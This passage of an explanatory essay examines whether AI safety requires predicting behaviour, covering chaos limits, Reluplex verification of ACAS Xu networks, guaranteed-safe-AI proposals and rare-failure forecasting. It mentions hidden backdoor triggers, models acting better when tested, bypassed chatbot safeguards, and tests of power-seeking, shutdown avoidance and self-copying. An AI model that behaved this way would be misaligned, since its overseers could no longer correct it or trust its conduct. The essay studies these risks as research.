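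Yampolskiy's claim is also narrower than his title, since he denies only that people can predict specific actions precisely and consistently. He accepts that they can do better than chance and can often predict the overall result without knowing the intermediate steps. He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

Yet Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow, as the proof of legality shows. He would also need the premise that people can avoid harm only by foreseeing specific actions.

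### The argument from growing intelligence

Yampolskiy compares people with a superintelligence. An argument from an online AI forum extends the comparison to every level of intelligence, using the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. It goes like this:

1. Acting well in many situations takes a good model of the world, so a more intelligent system has a better model.
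2. The system's actions depend on its model, so predicting them means capturing that model. This gets harder as the model improves, and an observer with a worse model eventually can't do it.
3. Predicting the system's goal gets harder too, because the system uses its model to work out how much reward each course of action will bring.
4. The prediction also has to be more accurate, because a more capable system with a slightly wrong goal can do more damage in pursuing it.
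5. Aligning a system, which means getting it to pursue the intended ends, requires predicting its actions or its goal. So alignment gets harder as intelligence grows.

Step 4 gives some reason to accept the conclusion, but step 3 confuses a goal with the estimates a system makes while pursuing it. As chess programs improve, their estimates of how good each position is become harder to follow, but the goal is still checkmate, as it was for the earliest programs. The trouble with trained systems is that nobody wrote the goal down, which is as true of weak systems as of strong ones.

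If people do know the goal, greater intelligence makes the outcome easier to predict. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends this from chess programs to AI systems that steer the real world towards a particular outcome. Such a system can be predictable and still dangerous, because the outcome it predictably reaches may be bad for people.

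*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a follow-up to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's essay written by one of them, draws a practical conclusion from the view that alignment requires prediction. It compares AI to fire, which people made safe by working out where to use it rather than by building safety into the flame. The comparison seems sensible, but it weakens the case that safety depends on predicting behaviour, because a brick hearth contains a flame much as the zookeeper's cage contains the tiger. One commenter objected that "inherently unsafe" doesn't follow from "inherently unpredictable" without a definition of safety. The reply was that a system with unknown goals is dangerous, and that ignorance is a reason for caution. Such caution is reasonable, but the reply doesn't prove that nobody can make such a system safe.

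### Chess without a complete list of rules

A better reply from those who think prediction is necessary is that nobody has written down all the rules for the world, as somebody has for chess. Programmers can prove that a chess program's moves are legal because they have those rules, and a hearth works because people know what fire can do.

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes two versions of chess. In logical chess, the universe consists of the board and the two players, and the rules are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they aren't looking. *real is rich*, a related AI Alignment Forum entry, adds sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat, and turning a badly designed circuit into a radio to reach a nearby wireless network. The legality proof excludes none of these actions, because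 it covers only the move the program outputs.

Another entry, *rich domain*, defines a domain as rich if people can't search through all its best strategies and its known rules don't let them easily rule out an event with certainty. Noughts and crosses, played as pure logic, is at one end of the scale, and the real world is at the other.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that this distinguishes general AI from a nuclear reactor, where engineers can list the specific things that could go wrong. If an AI works across thousands of situations, some of them new to everyone, there may be no simple way to specify which actions are good. Its developers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming people. They would also have to verify what the system is trying to do, because they couldn't check its behaviour in every situation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare them to an engineer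 who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but insists that the design is very safe. They admit this is awkward, but find it hard to see what other guarantee a general intelligence could have.

This is the best case for step 2 of the argument for diagnosis. It shows that a useful invariant is hard to state, but not that none exists. *Real is rich* proposes only that people should give nearly every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of having strategies that people can't anticipate, and it doesn't derive that number. Even if the number is right, people may be able to rule out a particular harm without anticipating every strategy.

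They can do so by limiting how a system can affect the world. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice is right because the program has no arm.

Some limits, such as the speed of light, apply to any system, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* concludes from the history of chess AI that superintelligence is not omnipotence. But limits this general rule out few of the harms that people worry about. Developers can set more useful limits by withholding things such as a network connection or the authority to make payments. These limits hold whatever the system decides, but only if the developers have thought of every route to the harm. The novice's reasoning, for example, fails if somebody gives the chess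 program a robot arm.

So unpredictable actions don't by themselves make harm unpredictable. Developers must still specify which harms they want to exclude, which is hard in itself, and find every way the system could cause them.

### The horizon set by chaos

A system can also have an unpredictable path without being intelligent at all, even if people know its rules completely. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measurement of the starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the error after time t is roughly ε·e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance δ. Setting ε·e^(λt) equal to δ and solving for t gives the horizon:

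T = ln(δ/ε) / λ

With λ = 1, an initial error of 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100,000), or about 11.5 time units. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units. Doubling the original horizon would require a measurement 100,000 times more precise.

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines this limit with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The first theorem holds that any consistent formal system that is capable of arithmetic, and whose theorems a program can list, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Ganguly considers an agent with a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model, and argues that it can't compute its own prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. To do so, it would have to decide, for every time t, whether its predictions stay within the tolerance from every starting point, a task he relates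 to the halting problem.

He only sketches a proof, and the sketch has a gap. By his formula, the error exceeds the tolerance once T has passed, so an agent that knows λ and the other constants never has to look further ahead than T. It therefore avoids the unlimited search that makes the halting problem undecidable. The claim may still be true of a class of environments broad enough to include every program, since there may be no general way to find λ for all of them.

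The claim is false for some individual environments. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If distance wraps around, so that 0.99 and 0.01 are 0.02 apart, a small error doubles at every step. An error of 10⁻⁶ grows to about 0.07 after 16 steps and 0.13 after 17, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the horizon is 16 steps. An agent can calculate this horizon for its own forecasts, whatever Gödel's theorems imply about other statements.

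Ganguly suggests that language models make more errors in long chains of reasoning because of finite prediction limits like this one. He calls the connection illustrative, not empirical, but concludes that long-horizon reasoning and self-verification inevitably degrade, even in highly capable systems. Neither chaos nor incompleteness implies this. The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, whereas a model can check an intermediate result or redo a calculation. Experiments would have to show whether its errors grow faster than it can correct them, and he reports none.

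Chaos doesn't rule out invariants either. In the doubling example, nobody with that measurement can say where the number will be after 17 steps, but it will never leave the range from 0 to 1. Some hazards, such as a storm hitting a particular city, depend on the exact path, so people have to keep measuring to predict them. With the numbers above, a new measurement every 11 time units would keep the error within the tolerance, but measuring prevents harm only if people can act on the warning in time.

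## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the plan to prove AI safe

Engineers have ruled out some hazards in advance even for trained neural networks, whose rules nobody wrote by hand. The best-studied example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. Replacing the table with 45 small neural networks reduced this to less than three megabytes. But a network also gives advice for situations between the points in the table, and any of that advice could be wrong. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't cover every input to a network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a program that could prove statements about all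 the inputs in a region at once.

### A safety property as a set of constraints

Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

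A safety property has two parts, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One of the properties concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. Its region contains every input for which:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- the intruder's heading is almost opposite to the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

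The condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. To prove this, the program searches the region for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete example of the fault. If it shows that none exists, the condition holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

### Why the general problem is NP-complete

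Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant to get x, and outputs max(0, x), a function called a ReLU. If x is positive, the unit is active and passes x on, and if x is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero.

Knowing which case applies to each unit would reduce the network to linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such systems, could then quickly determine whether a violation exists. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, as many as the 300-part machine in the opening section has states.

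Katz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this explosion for every network, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. They start from a known NP-complete puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of n clauses, each naming three variables or their negations, and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause contains at least one true item. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then check a clause with the items q₁, q₂ and q₃:

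y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The value of y is 1 if at least one of the three items is 1, and 0 otherwise. A negated variable is 1 − x, which a network can also compute. A last unit adds up all the clauses' y values, and the sum reaches n only if the inputs solve the puzzle. (A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the full construction has extra units that exclude values far from both.) Anyone with a fast way to answer questions about ReLU networks could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The problem is no harder than NP-complete, because checking a proposed violation takes only one run of the network.

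### How Reluplex avoided most of the splits

The obvious method is to guess a case for each unit in turn and try the other case if the guess fails. Reluplex delays guessing as long as possible. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. It has one input x and two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. Can the output be at least 0.5 if x lies between 0 and 1? Reluplex works as follows:

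1. It sets every variable to 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The two units must now add up to 0.5, so it sets the output of the unit for max(0, x) to 0.5.
3. The input of that unit is still 0, which contradicts its output. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and x has to follow.
4. With x = 0.5, the other unit has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct. Every constraint holds, so the answer is yes.

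Reluplex found the answer without considering any unit's two cases separately. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex also uses the limits of the region to calculate limits for each unit. If a unit's input can only be positive in this region, the unit is always active and needs no split. Each split narrows the limits on other units, and splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to fix the rest. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program identifies the guess that caused it and returns directly to that guess.

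General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, with four hours for each, the most successful of five other solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds for the slowest. It then took on ten more serious properties, of which these are six:

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
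| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | – |
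| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Violated by the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The proofs for the property in the top row took about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. For each of the ten properties, the program had to nest 69 splits or fewer on average.

The two properties were violated for different reasons. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the table it was supposed to replace, as simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain it. They could then run the same check on the new network and know whether the fault was gone from the whole region, which no set of tests could establish.

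The other violation was a mistake in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. Experts had therefore written a requirement that 35 of 36 networks violated harmlessly, even though the system has only five inputs and five outputs.

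Reluplex's proofs could also be wrong, because it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and kept them small, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition has compared tools for formally verifying neural networks since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) counted thirteen in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

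ACAS Xu is now an easy test. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about the 45 networks, using the same ten properties, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. Those questions include the one about strong turns that Reluplex could not answer. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but the methods have changed too. The best tools replace each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below, and use graphics processors to calculate limits on the outputs. If no violation is possible within those limits, the property is proved. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem and calculates tighter limits for each piece.

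The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition. A new tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of what the tools can do, because the size of the input region also matters. The questions about VGG-16 cover anything from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 colour values of an image. A proof that covers changes to one pixel is very little evidence of how the classifier will behave on a new photograph.

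In almost all the image problems, a tool must determine whether the network keeps its answer when each pixel of one particular picture changes by a tiny amount. For two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 such problems in the time allowed. It settled 38 of 60 problems that the organisers had selected to include many hard ones.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained in this way on a standard set of small pictures, classifies 84 per cent of them correctly. For 66 per cent, a tool could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 would not alter the answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures fall to 57 and 35 per cent.

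Verification is much further behind on language. The competition includes two small classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verification tool then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around several rewordings of one sentence. This check could be useful for a filter in front of a chatbot, but it covers neither the model that produces the numbers nor the chatbot itself.

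*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It certified the prediction for 40 per cent of the samples under very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. These certificates are weaker than the ones for ACAS Xu because the method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of two, which is supported by tests rather than a proof. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54 per cent, but it had let through some false certificates. Changes this small probably don't turn the text into any other sentence, so even a perfect certificate would give a developer little information about what the model will write next.

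The tools also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. To catch such errors, one set of problems applies the translation described above to 3-SAT puzzles whose answers are known. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a "proved" result is also trusting that a large program has no relevant bugs.

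### What a proof about one network leaves out

Even if all these proofs are correct, they don't show that an aircraft with ACAS Xu will avoid a collision. The property about an intruder straight ahead, for example, covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet, they meet in less than a second if they are at the same height, and a strong turn started at that moment moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. Proving that the network won't report "clear of conflict" at this point is useful, but whether the aircraft survives depends on advice it received much earlier.

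People want to know whether an aircraft that starts at a safe distance and follows the advice will stay at a safe distance. A proof of that must cover at least three things outside the network. First, the sensors may give the wrong position for the intruder. Engineers can allow for this by enlarging the region they check, so if the distance may be wrong by 50 feet, they prove the property for distances up to 50 feet beyond each end. Second, the intruder may turn, or there may be a second intruder, which the five inputs cannot represent. Third, the advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input, and the advice also determines which of the 45 networks is used next. A fault may therefore appear only over a long sequence of steps that each look reasonable on their own.

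Katz and colleagues left this larger question open. They suggested combining their method with earlier work on the lookup table, in which researchers looked for the situations where collisions can't occur.

For simpler systems, tools can already verify the whole loop. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the system's state. Alongside the controller, the developers train another network that marks some states as safe. A tool then has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that every marked state leads to another marked state. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state never breaks the rule, however long it runs. The marked set is an invariant, like the even number of parts in the machine that flips two at a time, except that a computer found it by training. Three tools settled all twelve problems,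 proving the properties in six and finding violations in the other six.

These proofs are possible because someone wrote down how the system moves. In a related problem about a small quadcopter, even the rules of motion are a neural network trained to approximate the real ones. A proof then covers the approximation, and someone must show separately that the real quadcopter behaves the same way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

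The most ambitious proposal is to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a family of methods with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
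- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a collision-avoidance system, the world model would contain the laws of flight and the manoeuvres an intruder could make. The specification might be that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, and the verifier would be developed from the tools above. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what limit is acceptable.

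The plan's main argument is that tests can't justify enough confidence that an AI is safe. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also have hidden a trigger in a model to make it misbehave, and cryptography can make such a trigger extremely hard to find. A system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Every conclusion from a test also assumes that the system will later face similar inputs, which becomes less likely as AI changes the world.

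They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory of bridges, the rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder to which Dalrymple belonged, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. Under the plan, experts, with help from AI, write the world model and the specification for a particular task. A powerful AI system then proposes a solution together with a proof, and a "gatekeeper" lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. The plan doesn't require anyone to trust the powerful system, because an invalid proof would fail the check.

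One proposed use is running an electricity grid, and the 2026 competition includes a modest version of this. A network predicts how much power each generator should supply, and the tools have to prove that its predictions roughly respect the grid's physical limits, such as the maximum flow through each line, when demand changes a little. The physics is well known, and the designers could add the relevant equations to the network as extra layers, but they note that their simulated changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

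### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Electricity grids suit this approach unusually well. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. He thinks the dangers that worry people most are too complicated to model in enough detail. Even with a perfect set of laws, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for instance, would require a far better model of human biology than any that exists, and information about the people who might be exposed.

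Proponents can reply that a model doesn't have to predict what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, where feasible, it should overapproximate, allowing for more possibilities than could really occur. For example, a model of an intruding aircraft could let it turn in any direction at any rate up to its physical maximum. A proof that covers all these manoeuvres also covers the one the pilot actually makes, so nobody has to predict it.

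This works well for aircraft, because an intruder's possible manoeuvres are limited enough for some courses to be safe against all of them. It works much less well for a chatbot. A model that includes everything a reader might do with an answer would include serious harm after almost any answer, so the verifier could approve hardly anything. Approving more would require a model that rules out some of what people might do, and those exclusions would have to be correct. Tasks such as running a factory or writing software with a precise specification fall between these two cases, and how widely guarantees can be used depends largely on how many valuable tasks are of that kind.

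Proponents can also point out that tests depend on assumptions about the world. A guarantee states its assumptions, so critics can examine them. This is an advantage, but the assumptions may still be false, and a certificate based on a wrong model may inspire more confidence than a test would.

The specification is also a problem because, as Dalrymple and colleagues admit, "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using many specifications at once, possibly learned from data. But a learned specification is itself a trained system that could be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so developers would have the same reasons to distrust it as they had to distrust the original AI. Defining harm for each setting seems more promising, though the mistaken ACAS Xu property shows that even narrow definitions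 need testing.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further and argues that safe machine learning is logically impossible. Yao reasons that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. To make the system safe, they would need to give it examples that cover every safety rule, but they couldn't produce those examples without the list they lack.

This confuses the rules for doing a task well with the rules for avoiding a particular harm. The rules for legal chess moves fit on a page, even though nobody can list the rules that make a chess program strong. Similarly, each safety property of an ACAS Xu network takes a few lines to state, although nobody wrote its 13,000 parameters by hand, and the proof doesn't depend on training examples. The argument is stronger for a rule like "avoid harm", which nobody knows how to state for every context. This is Dickson's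 problem again, but it applies only to some safety rules.

Yao also argues that proving a powerful AI safe could take longer than the age of the universe. His reason is that proving a system safe for every input is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that an arbitrary 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. The proof could take that long in the worst case, but tools now settle each of the questions about ACAS Xu in less than two minutes, even though those questions belong to a class that is just as hard. However, nobody has found a structure in today's largest models that makes such proofs manageable.

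He adds that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers don't pick at random. The number 0.5 has measure zero among the numbers from 0 to 1, yet it is easy to choose deliberately. Likewise, a developer can make a system obey a filter by forcing every output through it, however rare such systems are.

Of the three parts of the proposal, the verifier has advanced the most, and AI now helps build it, as Vibecheck shows. But better verifiers don't resolve Dickson's objection, because no solver can check whether a world model leaves out something important or whether a specification expresses what people want.

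### Proofs as evidence of understanding

Some alignment researchers care less about the certificate itself than about the understanding a proof requires. They think that if nobody can prove a system is safe, probably nobody understands it well enough to predict whether it is. They give the example of a program that sorts a list. The proof that it works doesn't check every possible list. It uses the same insight as the program, that a list is sorted if each item is in the right order relative to its neighbour, so once people have that insight, the proof takes little extra effort. Similarly, these researchers think the field lacks a clear idea of what "aligned" means, and that with one, experts could build a system that is safe by construction.

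They see the rest of engineering the same way. Engineers design a bridge from principles they understand, and use tests mainly to catch slips and forgotten effects. They also add a safety margin, for instance by making a beam twice as strong as necessary, but nobody knows which quantity to increase to give an AI system a similar margin.

Critics reply that ideas such as deception may have no exact definition. People can recognise clear cases of deception even though they disagree about borderline ones. Recognising clear cases is enough for useful tests, but a proof would need an exact boundary. It is also much easier to judge whether someone was manipulated in one conversation than to prove that a system will never manipulate anyone.

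Theory made bridges much safer, which is evidence for the value of understanding and supports the first view to some extent. But no engineer can prove that a bridge will never fall, so the history of bridges gives little support to the claim that understanding has to end in a proof.

ACAS Xu also shows that properties of a network can be proved without anyone understanding the network. Reluplex did this by treating the networks as a large set of equations and working through more than a million cases. The proofs don't explain why a network recommends a weak left turn in one place and a strong one in another. An engineer who wanted to know why the network went wrong after "weak left" would get an input that triggers the fault, but would still have to look for the cause.

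## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never cause a particular harm, but developers can try to estimate how often it will. The obvious method is to test the model many times and count the failures. If there are none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, and developers can use simple algebra to estimate how high it could be.

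Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and it passes n independent tests. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make such a clean record very unlikely, so a common upper limit is the p at which its chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is almost equal to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, or 3. After n clean tests, developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A million clean tests give a limit of three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

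Clean tests also don't show how far the failure rate is below the limit. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if the rate is well below 1/n, n tests will almost always produce zero failures, whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The limit holds only if people use the model the way the testers did. Suppose a model always fails on one odd phrasing, which makes up one in 10 million test queries. A million tests will probably miss it. If somebody posts the phrasing online and it grows to one in 1,000 queries, a billion uses will produce a million failures, over 300 times the limit. The limit also fails if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or if the tests are not independent, for example because they are rewordings of the same few hundred questions.

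### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting failures wastes information, because a query that produced no failure may have come close to producing one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 99 times and dangerous instructions the hundredth time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of queries:

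1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample and keep the ten highest.
2. They convert each into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are (one query in 100, one in 1,000 and so on). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the points should lie close to a straight line.
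4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

For example, suppose one query in 10 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, one in 100 at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 at least 10⁻². The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in rarity, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 will reach 0.1 and one in 100,000 about 0.3. A developer who ran 1,000 such queries once each would probably see no failures.

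Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes only a single run of the model. They then used a small set of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a large set would be, and compared the forecast with the actual value.

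When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes and the four models they tested, 72 per cent were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. These were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

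In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term from the instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested the forecasting method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the sample had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The simpler method was off by about 1.9, but it matched the forecasts when they averaged over ten questions. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended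 tasks.

Small risks add up across queries, so the riskiest query isn't the only concern. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of only 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. The method can also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, though its forecasts are off by a factor of 20 on average.

A forecast that reaches a hundred times beyond the sample improves on the 3/n limit, but it depends on two assumptions. First, the later queries must come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens otherwise, though they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Second, the line must stay straight far beyond the data. They tested it on sets at most a thousand times larger than the sample, but popular models receive billions of queries a day. The second assumption could fail for a model with a hidden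 trigger. If the model behaves perfectly until it receives a secret phrase, no other query comes close to setting it off, so even the riskiest queries in the sample give no warning.

### Estimating a rare output from the network's structure

Such a trigger would still have to exist in the network's parameters, or weights. The Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on alignment theory, wants to calculate the probability of a rare failure from those weights, without first having to observe one.

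Its early experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton fed them random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would predict a specified token (a word or piece of a word) next. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

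Two of the four methods used *importance sampling*, which changes the mix of inputs so that the rare output becomes more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new mix, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other two methods extrapolated from the network's internal activity. The better of these split each recorded internal state into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produced the rare token.

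Importance sampling performed best, but it works only if the search finds an input that causes the failure, and for some systems nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, but anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

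Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a different weakness in the method that recombines internal states. It makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and it tends to overestimate rare events. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a chance of 10⁻⁸ is eight successive chances of one in ten. It was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. The older method's tendency to overestimate can still make it the better choice if underestimates do much more harm than overestimates.

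The Alignment Research Center has since adopted the more general goal of matching or beating random sampling by reasoning from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how much this could achieve. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and somebody has learned from the network's internals that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

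In this example, if a single mechanism in the network causes all three conditions together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The method therefore needs a correct account of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

### Results for random networks

The centre's best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start from a known distribution of inputs, in which each number follows a bell curve. They use this distribution and the weights to calculate the means and variances of the units in the first layer, the correlations between units, and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution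 departs from a bell curve. They then use these statistics to calculate the second layer's, and so on to the output.

They tested networks with up to 256 units per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. At the largest width, with two hidden layers, their best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Their theory implies that this version would outperform sampling in a wide enough network, but nobody knows whether any such method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

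In another test, on rare events, they estimated the chance that an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. With that much computation, sampling can't reliably estimate probabilities much below one in 5,695. Their method had a relative error of under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

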